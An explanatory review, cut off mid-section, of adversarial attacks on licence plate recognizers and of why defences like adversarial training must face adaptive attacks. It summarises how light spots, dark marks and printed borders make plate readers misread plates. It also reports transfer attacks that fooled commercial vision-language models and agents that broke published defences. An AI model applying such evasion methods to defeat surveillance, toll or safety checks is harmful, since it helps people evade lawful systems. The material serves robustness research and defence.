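# Adversarial training and input preprocessing as defences for licence plate recognizers, and their limits

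## How plate readers work and how they are made to misread

An automatic licence plate reader finds the number plate in a camera image and turns it into text. Car parks use that text to open barriers and charge fees, toll roads use it to bill drivers, and police forces use it to catch vehicles that run red lights or appear on a watch list. Current plate readers use neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example images.

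An attacker can search for a small change to an image that leaves it legible to a person but makes a neural network misread it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this effect in image classifiers in 2013, and from 2019 several groups demonstrated it on plate readers. The two most commonly proposed defences are adversarial training, which adds such altered images to the training data, and input preprocessing, which filters or rebuilds the image before the network reads it. Fewer researchers try to detect altered plates or to prove that a change of limited size cannot alter the reading. How well these defences work depends on how the plate reader turns pixels into characters and on what the attacker can change.

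### From camera image to string

*Adversarial Attacks on License Plate Recognition Systems* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2020) divides the process into four steps: collecting the image, preprocessing it, locating the plate and reading it. The camera captures the whole scene, and image quality varies with weather, light, angle and distance. Preprocessing consists of routine operations such as greyscale conversion or edge detection, which engineers added to make plates easier to read long before anyone worried about attacks.

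A first network, the detector, then locates the plate and outputs a box around it with a confidence score. Software cuts out the boxed area (the crop), resizes it and passes it to a second network, the recognizer, which outputs the characters. The resized crop is small. HyperLPR, an open-source Chinese plate reader that several of the attacks below target, shrinks it to 160 by 40 pixels, so each of the seven characters on a standard Chinese plate gets fewer than 23 pixels of width.

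If the detector misses the plate, the system returns nothing. If it finds the plate but draws the box badly, the recognizer works from a poor crop and may misread a plate it would otherwise have read correctly.

Older recognizers cut the cropped plate image into single characters and classified each one separately, so a bad cut spoiled the reading however good the classifier was. In *RoLMA*, Zha, Meng and colleagues contrast this with end-to-end recognition, in which one network reads the whole plate without cutting it up. End-to-end recognizers commonly output their reading in one of two ways.

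One design has a classifier for each position in the plate's string. The network outputs a grid of probabilities with a row for each position and a column for each possible character, and the software takes the most probable character in every row. A padding symbol fills the rows that a short plate doesn't use. The recognizer in fast-alpr, an open-source system, has this kind of output. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) attacked fast-alpr with a printed border around the plate.

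The other design treats the plate as a sequence of unknown length and uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The network processes the crop in narrow vertical slices, more of them than there are characters, and for each slice it outputs probabilities over all the characters plus a "blank". Decoding takes the most probable symbol in each slice, merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. If the slices give 8, 8, blank, 8, B, B, blank, merging leaves 8, blank, 8, B, blank, and deleting the blanks leaves 88B. The blank between the eights keeps them from being merged into one.

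Many slice-by-slice sequences collapse to the same string, and training has to count them all. If p_t(a_t) is the probability that the network gives to symbol a_t in slice t, the probability of a string y given the image x is

P(y | x) = Σ_a Π_t p_t(a_t),

where the sum runs over every sequence a that collapses to y. Training raises this quantity for the correct string. The appeal is that nobody has to mark where each character begins and ends in the training images.

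The designs allow different errors. With one classifier per position, a disturbance typically swaps one character for another. A CTC recognizer can also add or drop characters, because a single slice that changes from blank to a letter can add that letter to the string. Gu and colleagues saw this in HyperLPR, which returned eight or nine characters for some altered images of a seven-character plate. A simple format check will catch strings that are too long.

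### Why one wrong character spoils the reading

Parking systems and police databases look up a vehicle by its full plate number, so a reading with even one wrong character matches either no vehicle or someone else's.

A recognizer's accuracy per character overstates how often it reads a whole plate correctly, because one wrong character makes the whole reading wrong. If it reads each character of a seven-character plate correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it reads the whole plate correctly with probability p⁷. An accuracy of 99% per character therefore gives about 93% of plates read correctly, 95% gives about 70%, and 90% gives about 48%. Reading 99% of plates correctly requires about 99.86% accuracy per character.

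Treating character errors as independent is an approximation, because glare or blur tends to ruin several characters on the same plate. The same number of errors leads to fewer misread plates when they are clustered than when they are scattered. A reader that gets 95% of characters right on average could read anywhere from 65% of seven-character plates correctly, if no plate has more than one error, to 95%, if every misread plate has all seven characters wrong.

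An attacker, though, needs only one misread character to make the whole plate wrong, so will target the easiest character rather than an average one. Characters differ widely in how easily an attack can change their reading. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attack on License Plate Recognition System*, attacked the ten digits separately and simulated changes of size, lighting and angle. In one version of their method, the attack succeeded on average 97.4% of the time against a 0 and 79.7% of the time against a 1. Zha and colleagues likewise report that some characters would not turn into certain others however long the search ran.

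### Perturbations, budgets and access

A perturbation is a change to the input, chosen to make the network err while a person still reads the plate correctly. If f is the recognizer, x the image, y the true string and δ the perturbation, the attacker wants f(x + δ) ≠ y. The perturbation must stay within a limit, called the budget, because painting over the whole plate would defeat any plate reader. For noise, the budget usually caps the change to each pixel, say at eight grey levels out of 255. For marks on the plate, it might cap their total area.

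An attack's success rate means little without a limit on how much noise the attacker can add. Gu and colleagues report that they produced a misread version of each of their images once they found suitable settings, but they let the strength of the noise vary from image to image, and enough noise will make any recognizer fail. Their single worked example is more informative. In it, HyperLPR misread a plate at a noise setting of 0.022, which is between five and six grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

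An attacker may aim for disruption or impersonation. Disruption means causing any wrong or missing reading, which is enough to escape a toll. Impersonation is harder because it means causing one chosen wrong reading, such as the number of a car with a parking permit. In *On the feasibility of attacking Thai LPR systems with adversarial examples*, Jiamsuchon, Suaboot and Rattanavipanon (2023) add an intermediate goal, which is to cause any wrong reading that has the form of a real number. They reason that such a reading, unlike a malformed string, doesn't invite a manual check.

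Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute, for every pixel, which direction of change raises the network's error. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights instead of the image. Anyone can download the weights of open-source readers such as HyperLPR. Kalidasu and Ganapathy also defend the white-box assumption for closed systems, on the usual security principle that a defender shouldn't count on the design staying secret.

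An attacker who lacks the weights but has query access (often called black-box access) can submit many images and use the outputs to search for one that is misread. Without query access, the attacker can compute a perturbation on another network and hope that it also works on the target. When it does, this is called transfer.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a recognizer reads correctly. Chen and colleagues measured 96.3% for HyperLPR, 86.5% for a reader built on PaddlePaddle and 84.1% for EasyPR. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the recognizer reads correctly under every perturbation within the budget. No experiment can try every permitted perturbation, so researchers run an attack and count the plates that are still read correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better search might have found perturbations that cause more misreadings.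 If the recognizer has a defence, a better search includes an adaptive attack, which is computed against the defended system with knowledge of the defence.

Most papers on attacks report success rates, which can be converted into robust accuracy only if we know what share of the plates the recognizer read correctly before the attack. Zha and colleagues attacked 2,000 plates that HyperLPR had read correctly and made it misread 97.30% of them. Its robust accuracy on that set, under that attack budget, was therefore at most 2.7%.

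### Noise, marks and surroundings

The attacks on plate readers alter three different things, and the access that they require differs more than their success rates do.

Faint noise spread over the image is the classic laboratory perturbation. Gu and colleagues used it on HyperLPR, and *Adv-Plate Attack* (Kwon and Baek, 2021) confined it to the plate area. Kalidasu and Ganapathy point out that the attacker has to insert such noise after the camera has taken the picture and before the network processes it. That is difficult, and somebody with that much access to a toll operator's system could probably do simpler damage, such as editing the output. Noise experiments are still useful for measuring how fragile a recognizer is, partly because the limit on the noise is so easy to state, but they are weak evidence of what a driver could do.

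Marks on the plate require no access to the system at the moment of capture, because the camera photographs them with the plate. Zha and colleagues used spots of light, and Chen and colleagues used small dark patches that could pass for mud. Kalidasu and Ganapathy list another spot attack, by Qian and colleagues in 2019, that also imitated natural dirt. Marks can change far fewer pixels than noise does. Those of Chen and colleagues changed about 0.4% of the pixels, while each of the four noise methods in the same comparison changed more than 90%. However, many jurisdictions forbid covering or altering a plate. Electronic plates may offer attackers another route. *CIAplates*, by Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, describes an attack through the display of commercially available electronic plates.

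Patterns around the plate leave the plate itself untouched. They can lower the detector's confidence or stretch its box so that part of the pattern ends up in the crop, where it can disturb the recognizer as well.

### The attack record from 2019 to 2023

The table covers the main published attacks of the period, all of them on the recognizer and all using noise or marks.

| Work | System attacked | What could be changed | Access needed | Test | Result |
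| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zha and colleagues | HyperLPR | Light on the plate | Weights (white-box) | Digital; camera, one parked car | Digital: 97.30% disruption, 89.15% impersonation. Camera: 843 of 922 usable frames misread |
| Qian and colleagues | A convolutional recognizer | Spots on the plate | Outputs only | Digital | 93.3% impersonation, according to Kalidasu and Ganapathy |
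| Gu and colleagues | HyperLPR | Noise or blur on the cropped plate | Weights, and the image after capture | Digital | Examples of misreadings, no success rate at a fixed budget |
| Kwon and Baek | A neural plate reader | Noise on the plate area | The image after capture | Digital | Accuracy down to 20% and 15% with two methods |
| Chen and colleagues | HyperLPR and other readers | Dark marks on the plate | Outputs and confidence scores | Digital; camera | 98.6% success in the digital test |
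| Jiamsuchon and colleagues | Tesseract, Google's text recognition engine | Pixels of the plate image | Outputs only | Digital, 100 synthetic plates | 70% for one chosen number, 91% with ten candidates |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other because each group chose its own budget, plates and definition of success. Jiamsuchon and colleagues used the strictest definition. They showed the altered images to people and counted an attack as successful only if the person found every character legible and read the original number. They reached 91% by generating ten candidates for each plate, each aimed at a different valid number, and having someone pick the one that looked most like the original. In their comparison of earlier work, Kalidasu and Ganapathy list that figure under disruption, although the attack also had to produce a well-formed number. They also give 89.5% for the impersonation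 rate that Zha and colleagues reported as 89.15%, so the second-hand figure for Qian and colleagues calls for some caution too.

"Impersonation" is also too strong a word for what these experiments achieved. Zha and colleagues picked a character of the plate at random and tried to make HyperLPR read it as a different one, so their 89.15% applies to numbers that closely resemble the true one. The examples that Jiamsuchon and colleagues print likewise differ from the original by a single consonant. Making one car pass for an arbitrary other car is much harder.

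As a control, Zha and colleagues decorated the same 2,000 images with light spots of random number, colour, brightness, size and position. HyperLPR still read 96.95% of them correctly. Only 1.90% produced a false reading, compared with 97.30% when a search chose the spots. HyperLPR therefore copes well with stray light, and its accuracy on dirty or badly lit plates that had not been attacked would not have revealed its vulnerability. The result also matters for defences, because training on random spots may give quite different protection from training on spots chosen by a search.

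Attacks in that study also succeeded more often on photographed plates than on synthetic ones. Disruption worked on 99.7% of the photographed plates and 94.9% of the synthetic ones, and impersonation on 92.6% and 85.7%. Zha and colleagues explain that the photographs were often blurred, so HyperLPR had lower confidence in the correct characters and a smaller change was enough to make it misread them. If that is right, tests on clean synthetic plates, such as those of Jiamsuchon and colleagues, may understate the danger to a working system.

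Evidence from real cameras is much thinner than the digital evidence, and neither of the two tests described here involved a moving vehicle. Zha and colleagues filmed one stationary car from two to three metres away, in two one-minute videos. They discarded the blurred frames, which left 922 of 1,600, and found that the plate reader had misread 843 of those (91.43%). The share would be about 53% of all 1,600 frames if none of the discarded ones would have given a wrong number, an assumption that favours the plate reader. Because the 922 frames all show the same plate, they are closer to a single observation than to 922 independent ones. Chen and colleagues tested one plate in a laboratory in six settings, by day and by night, at one and five metres and at two angles. The plate reader returned the same wrong number all six times, with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with 0.92 to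 0.98 for the unaltered plate.

Rejecting readings below a confidence threshold is not enough to stop these attacks, because misreadings often come with high scores. Gu and colleagues obtained wrong strings from HyperLPR with confidence above 0.95, while their unaltered example plate scored 0.99. A threshold high enough to reject the misreadings would also reject many correct readings.

The evidence on transfer is suggestive but limited. Gu and colleagues took six altered images of one plate, all made to fool HyperLPR, and submitted them to a commercial reader from the Chinese company Baidu, whose network they knew nothing about. It misread five and could not identify the sixth, but it never returned the same string as HyperLPR. One of the six was an impersonation attempt aimed at the last character, and Baidu's reader got that character right and two others wrong. Chen and colleagues saw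 similar variation when they gave three readers images meant to pass for a vehicle with access to a car park. The car park's own system produced the same number both times, while the readers from Baidu and OpenALPR produced others. An attacker who doesn't have a reader's weights and cannot query it may therefore be able to prevent a correct reading, but has little reason to expect a particular false one.

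## Why a defence must be tested by an attacker who knows it

The altered images that fooled a plate reader before a defence was added show only the old reader's mistakes, and someone who wants to defeat the defended reader will look for new ones. Those images make a ready test set, but a reader that now gets most of them right may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Many early defences of image classifiers rested on this kind of evidence, and stronger attacks promptly defeated them, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recall in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

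### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses images perturbed without regard to the defence, usually by attacking the undefended network. Researchers use the same images whichever defence they are testing.

An adaptive attack starts once the defence is complete. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an attack in which the attacker uses knowledge of the finished defence and is limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker may know and change. The attacker therefore has the same budget as in the fixed test. If the designers later change the defence, the attack has to start again on the new version. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to the final evaluation of a network on test data.

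### Why one attack gives only an upper bound

Let h be the defended reader, B the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and x_1, …, x_n the test plates with true strings y_1, …, y_n. The robust accuracy of h is

R(h) = (1/n) Σ_i min_{δ ∈ B} 1[h(x_i + δ) = y_i],

where 1[…] equals 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum selects the worst perturbation for each plate. Since changing nothing is also permitted, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

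An attack a delivers one perturbation per plate, δ_a(x_i), the best that it could find. The experimenter then measures

R_a(h) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[h(x_i + δ_a(x_i)) = y_i].

R(h) is the minimum of R_a(h) over all attacks a, so R(h) ≤ R_a(h) for every attack. A careless search for attacks gives a higher figure than a thorough one, and readers can't tell from the figure alone which kind of search produced it.

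Using several attacks gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy if the experimenter counts a plate as misread whenever any of them succeeds, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Suppose that out of 100 plates, one attack causes misreadings of plates 1 to 30 and another of plates 21 to 50. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%. Together they leave 50%, and the true robust accuracy may be anything from 0 to 50%.

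The "robust accuracy" reported in papers is usually R_a for one standard attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term to accuracy under a search with a fixed number of steps. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), researchers now commonly use a standardized attack such as AutoAttack, a package of complementary attacks that needs no tuning.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) shows how much a defence's measured accuracy can depend on the attack. It introduces a defence for CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and the defence includes an alarm for perturbed images. The paper tests it with an attack designed both to cause an error and to avoid setting off the alarm, where a number β sets the weight of the second aim. Accuracy was 39.6% with β at 0, 27.2% at 0.1 and 34.7% at 1. The defence was identical in all three runs, so its robust accuracy is at most 27.2%, and an untested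 value of β might bring it lower. Accuracy rose at β = 1 because the attack was worse at causing errors, as even the undefended network got 2.6% of the images right, up from 0.0% at β = 0. The defence still helped against the best of these attacks, since without it the accuracy at β = 0.1 was only 0.3%.

The defender therefore has a heavier burden of proof than the attacker. According to Athalye and colleagues, a defender has to show that there is no way past the defence, because an attacker needs to find only one.

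### Errors of the old reader and errors of the new one

The argument from a fixed test to robustness runs as follows.

1. Researchers altered a set of plates until the undefended reader misread them.
2. The defended reader reads most of these altered plates correctly.
3. Therefore the defended reader reads most perturbed plates correctly.
4. Therefore the defended reader is robust.

The measurements may be sound, but the conclusion about "most perturbed plates" doesn't follow from them. The researchers chose images that the undefended reader got wrong, while an attacker facing the defended reader will choose images that the defended reader gets wrong. The conclusion assumes that the perturbations that fool the defended reader are among those that fooled the undefended one. Nothing in the experiment supports this assumption, because adding a filter or retraining the weights changes how the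 reader maps pixels to strings and so can introduce new errors.

Suppose a recognizer tells B from 8 by the score 3a − b − 1, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive score means B and a negative one means 8. An attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. As a defence, an engineer replaces both pixels with their average before passing them to the recognizer.

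| Image of a B | a | b | Score without the defence | Score with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 (B) | 0.1 (B) |
| Perturbed to fool the undefended recognizer | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 (8) | 0.1 (B) |
| Perturbed to fool the defended recognizer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 (B) | −0.1 (8) |

Averaging cancels the original perturbation completely, so a fixed test would show full recovery. But an attacker can still fool the defended recognizer within the same budget by darkening both pixels. The undefended recognizer reads that image correctly, so a test set made of its errors could not have contained it.

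Reading most perturbed plates correctly also doesn't make a recognizer robust. A recognizer could be right under 99.9% of the permitted perturbations of every plate and still have a robust accuracy of zero, because an attacker needs only one perturbation per plate that causes a misreading and can search for it.

The same thing happens with real networks. Mixup Inference, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, blends the input with other images, classifies the blends and averages the results. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network without this step was 42.5% accurate under attack. With it, accuracy was 63.4% on perturbations computed without knowledge of the defence, and roughly 57% under the designers' own adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their search for perturbations, accuracy fell to 43.9%, so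 the defence added at most 1.4 points, compared with about 21 in the fixed test.

A fixed test is still useful as a first check, because a defence that fails against old perturbations isn't worth testing further. Passing it means little, though. Tramèr and colleagues remark that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard", and add that for any given attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops only that attack.

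### What happened when others re-tested published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 machine learning conference ICLR. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the network's weights, but none had a proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and most white-box attacks follow it. A defence can spoil it by rounding pixel values, adding randomness, or passing the image through a very long chain of computations. The usual search for images that fool the network then fails, but those images still exist. Athalye and colleagues used searches that worked around the spoiled gradients, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

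They couldn't reduce accuracy below what had been claimed for the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training. Those claims were modest. On CIFAR-10, one network kept 47% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about eight grey levels, and the other kept 15% when the limit was about half that.

A reader can sometimes spot an inadequate test from the published results alone. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, represents each pixel as a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under perturbations they had computed on another network. An attacker who knows the weights can do anything that one without them can, so a white-box attack that does less damage than transferred perturbations must be a poor one. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy to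 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Another warning sign is accuracy that stays above zero however large the perturbation budget becomes, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image.

Designers responded by running adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of each substantially below its published figure. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but reported on every one they chose. Some of the defences they count as circumvented kept some accuracy under attack, though they add that most of the thirteen were no more robust than an ordinary baseline network. The designers of twelve of the thirteen replied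 and confirmed the results.

Some of the designers' own adaptive tests had failed because they reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without considering how the new defence differed. Others had failed because the search maximized a quantity that could rise without causing any misclassification. The re-tests needed no new techniques. They treated the defence and the network as one system, found the part on which the protection depends, and gave the search a goal that matches what the attacker wants. This takes judgement about each defence, which Tramèr and colleagues doubt any tool can replace. AutoAttack had been run on four of the same defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partially, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely. Accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore still an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack, and that bound is sometimes loose.

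Defences have continued to fail when re-tested. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested a method that combines a network's internal signals at several noisy image resolutions. The table compares their results with three of the earlier ones. In every row, the attacker can change each pixel by up to about eight grey levels. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

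| Defence | Images | Accuracy that the designers claimed under attack | Accuracy in the re-test | Re-tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Mixup Inference | CIFAR-10 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% | Zhang and colleagues |
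| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% | Zhang and colleagues |

Attackers can also make mistakes when they test a defence. An earlier version of the re-test by Zhang and colleagues overstated the damage because a bug made their perturbations ten times larger than the defence's budget allowed. After they fixed the bug, the defence still lost most of its claimed accuracy. Such errors are easy to find once the perturbed images are public, because anyone can measure the perturbation and run the network. There is no comparable check for a claim that no perturbation can succeed, unless the claim comes with a proof.

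Results from 2025 are more mixed than the tallies of 2018 and 2020. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) is the closest to plate reading, because a plate reader's detector is the same general type of network. Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the eleven defences it covers against printed or pasted patches, although those with complex or random components held up relatively well. That result needs further testing, because random components can make a defence look strong when the attack is weak, as in several of the 2018 cases. Among defences that alter the image first, *DRIFT* (2025) reports that JPEG compression falls close to zero under adaptive attack, while its own method keeps about 60% on one network, though that figure comes from the method's designers. *Keep It Real* (2025) finds that one compression method collapses and that methods which rebuild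 a realistic image lose little.

Results from old fixed tests are still cited. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, describe defensive distillation, a training method that was supposed to cut attack success from 95% to under 0.5%. Their entry attributes the improvement to gradients that shrink by a factor of 10³⁰. It doesn't mention Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack on the method, published as *Defensive Distillation Is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A defence that hides the direction of attack but leaves the weakness in place would be expected to produce gradients that small.

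### How much does an attacker on the road know?

An engineer who builds plate readers could accept all of this and still object that the re-tests assumed the wrong attacker. They gave the attacker the weights, a full description of the defence, unlimited attempts and control of every pixel after capture. Someone driving past a roadside camera has none of these. The camera shows the driver no output, so the driver can't tell whether a change to the plate worked or improve it step by step. The search that Jiamsuchon and colleagues used needed the recognizer's output throughout its 300 rounds on each image. A commercial vendor needn't publish its weights or preprocessing, and it can change both in a software update. Every attempt on the road also risks a fine where the law forbids altering a plate. The driver therefore has to use a pattern made for another reader and hope that it works on this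 one, which is the situation a fixed test simulates.

This objection is serious and may be right for some installations, but it holds only if the attacker has no other way to get the plate reader or something close to it.

For open-source readers that assumption is false. An attacker can run HyperLPR or fast-alpr at home, see every output and inspect every weight, so it doesn't matter that the roadside camera shows them no output. The attacker doesn't even have to look inside the program. *GRAPHITE* (2020) describes an attack that treated a plate reader as a black-box command-line tool. In tests on photographs of two real plates, the reader failed on 82.5% of the images of one and 67.5% of the images of the other. Without the attack, it had read every image of the first plate correctly but only 82.5% of the images of the second, so some of the failures on the second plate would have happened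 anyway.

Closed readers are harder to obtain, but a vendor that installs the same software in thousands of cameras is relying on nobody extracting it from a stolen unit or leaking it from inside the company. Kalidasu and Ganapathy model an attacker who has acquired both the weights and the source code. After a leak, the vendor would have to retrain the network and update every camera, if it found out at all. The defence is even harder to keep secret, because there are only a few well-known kinds and the research on them is public. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they argue that a convincing threat model should assume the attacker at least knows the architecture and training method and can submit queries. Query access assumes too much for a highway camera, but it suits a car park better, where the attacker can see whether the barrier opens.

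An attacker who has neither the target's weights nor any answers from it must rely on transfer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition*, consider attacks without the weights more practical than white-box ones for this reason, and they rate most text recognizers as poor at resisting perturbations. The most striking recent evidence comes from outside plate reading. For *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on public CLIP networks and submitted the images to commercial models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. They did not know these models' architectures or weights, and they used only basic techniques that researchers had known for years. In hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake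 one person for another or accept a forbidden image, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

That result shows that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't by itself prevent a targeted attack, but a pattern on a car may not transfer as well. The models received the images as files rather than through a camera at an unknown distance and angle. The paper attributes the transfer to low-level visual features that such models share, and a small recognizer trained only on plates may share fewer of these with other recognizers. The direct evidence on plates is the handful of images that Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tried on other readers. These images often prevented a correct reading but rarely produced the intended false one.

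The engineer's objection therefore applies much more strongly to impersonation than to disruption. A driver who only wants to avoid a toll does not need to know which wrong string the plate reader produced.

The objection does not fully justify the fixed test even for an attacker who depends on transfer, because such an attacker can choose which network to compute the perturbation on, and one that already includes a common defence is an obvious candidate. A realistic test for a closed reader would include perturbations from several substitutes, some of them defended. Perturbations computed only on the undefended version of the same reader simulate the odd case of an attacker who knows its weights but not its defence.

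### Raising the cost of an attack

A defence can usefully make a plate reader harder to attack without making it robust. A car park operator may be satisfied if last year's patterns stop working and an expert needs a week to make a new one. A fixed test can support the claim that last year's patterns no longer work, but it can't show how long a new one would take, because nobody in the test tried to make one.

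A claim that a defence makes attacks harder needs measurement as much as a claim of robustness does, and the measured gain can be small. Tramèr and colleagues tested a speech transcription defence that transcribes the opening of a recording separately and compares the result with the opening of the full transcript. Forcing a chosen false transcript on the undefended system took a median change of 41 units, on a scale of 65,536, compared with 46 units when the defence was in place. The defence increased the required change by about 12%, which few people would consider worthwhile.

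Making an attack slower to compute protects a plate reader just as little. Athalye and colleagues point out that a network is no more robust because finding a perturbation takes ten seconds instead of one. The attacker searches once, in advance, and can use the result for as long as the reader stays the same. Having to repeat the search is a greater obstacle. Kalidasu and Ganapathy tailored their printed border to a single vehicle, plate and reader, so another driver would need a new search, and an operator who changed the network might force every driver to start again.

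The hardest part of defeating a new defence has been the expert work of understanding it and designing an attack for it. Software is starting to do some of that work. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues had language-model agents try to break defences from the research literature without human help. A combination of their strongest agents broke 87% of the defences whose code had been simplified for teaching and 37% of those in researchers' original code. Those agents used 2025 models, so a defence that is useful mainly because it takes a specialist to defeat has probably become less useful since.

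## Adversarial training: how it works and what it costs

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences in 2018, and only the two based on adversarial training kept the accuracy that their designers had claimed. Adversarial training changes the network's weights rather than its input. Each training step searches for perturbations that raise the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed images. Training therefore takes several times as much computation, and the network usually becomes less accurate on unaltered images. The protection depends on which perturbations the designer let the search use.

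### The min-max objective

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as

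min_θ E_{(x, y) ∼ D} [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the network, L for the loss, and E for the average over images x with correct answers y from the distribution D. S is the budget, expressed as the set of all permitted perturbations. In their experiments, S contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, or eight grey levels. A budget of zero gives ordinary training, as *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) notes.

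The objective uses a loss as a trainable substitute for robust accuracy. Robust accuracy counts correct readings, and that count usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so it has no useful gradient. The loss does change, so training can use its gradient to adjust the weights.

The maximum is nested inside the minimum, so the worst perturbation depends on the current weights and must be searched for again after every update. Collecting altered plates once and adding them to the training set is much weaker, because the network soon learns to read those images correctly and they are no longer its worst cases. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made the current form of adversarial training standard, makes a similar objection to training on perturbations computed on other networks. An attacker who knows the weights of a network trained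 that way can still reliably make it fail.

### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximate search called projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss by descending on its negative. One training step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and give each a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every pixel.
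3. Move each pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, so that δ becomes δ + α · sign(∇_δ L).
4. Cut any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically ten times in all.
6. Update the weights on the N perturbed images: θ becomes θ − η · (1/N) Σ_i ∇_θ L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i), where η is the learning rate.

Bartoldson and colleagues use ten search steps of two grey levels each. Suppose a pixel starts three levels brighter than in the original, and the gradient keeps pointing towards more brightness. The difference grows to five, then seven, then nine, which the projection cuts to eight. If the gradient then reverses, the next step reduces the difference to six. The difference can go from −8 to +8 in eight steps, so ten are enough to reach any perturbation at the edge of that range.

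PGD may still miss the worst perturbation. The 2017 paper argues that it comes close enough for training, because searches from different random starting points often ended at similar losses. A single large step is not enough, because networks trained on one-step perturbations failed against multi-step PGD, according to *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

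An attack that is strong enough for training can be too weak for the final test. The documentation of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example with only 50 images. One adversarially trained network had 58% accuracy under plain PGD, but 52% under two of the four attacks in AutoAttack combined.

### What changes for a plate

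A photograph in a standard benchmark has one correct label, whereas a plate has a string. If the recognizer has a classifier for each of K positions, the loss is a sum over positions:

L = −Σ_{k=1}^{K} log p_k(y_k | x + δ).

For a CTC recognizer, the loss is −log P(y | x + δ), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct string. The search and the update work as before, with one perturbation covering the whole crop. The CTC loss also rises when the network becomes likely to add or drop a character, so the search can find perturbations like those that made HyperLPR return eight or nine characters.

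Summing the loss over characters creates a problem that single-label classifiers don't have. Suppose a perturbation lowers the probability of the correct character to 0.6 in each of seven positions. The loss is −7 ln 0.6, or about 3.6, but the recognizer reads the whole plate correctly. Another perturbation leaves six correct characters at 0.99 but lowers the seventh to 0.1 and gives a wrong character 0.9 in that position. The loss is about 2.4, but the plate is misread. Maximizing the sum therefore selects the first perturbation, although an attacker would choose the second. Tramèr and colleagues found the same mismatch in weak tests of other defences.

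A designer could run a separate search against each character position and train on whichever result comes closest to an error. With seven positions and ten steps each, that takes seventy search steps per image. Letting the search concentrate on the weakest character would take less computation.

The recognizer also has to be very robust on each character. When an attack is limited by how much each pixel can change, the attacker can use the full limit on every character, because the characters occupy different pixels. If errors on different characters are independent, the recognizer must read each character correctly about 98.5% of the time under attack to read 90% of seven-character plates correctly.

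All this protects only the recognizer. The detector would need adversarial training of its own.

### The price in computation

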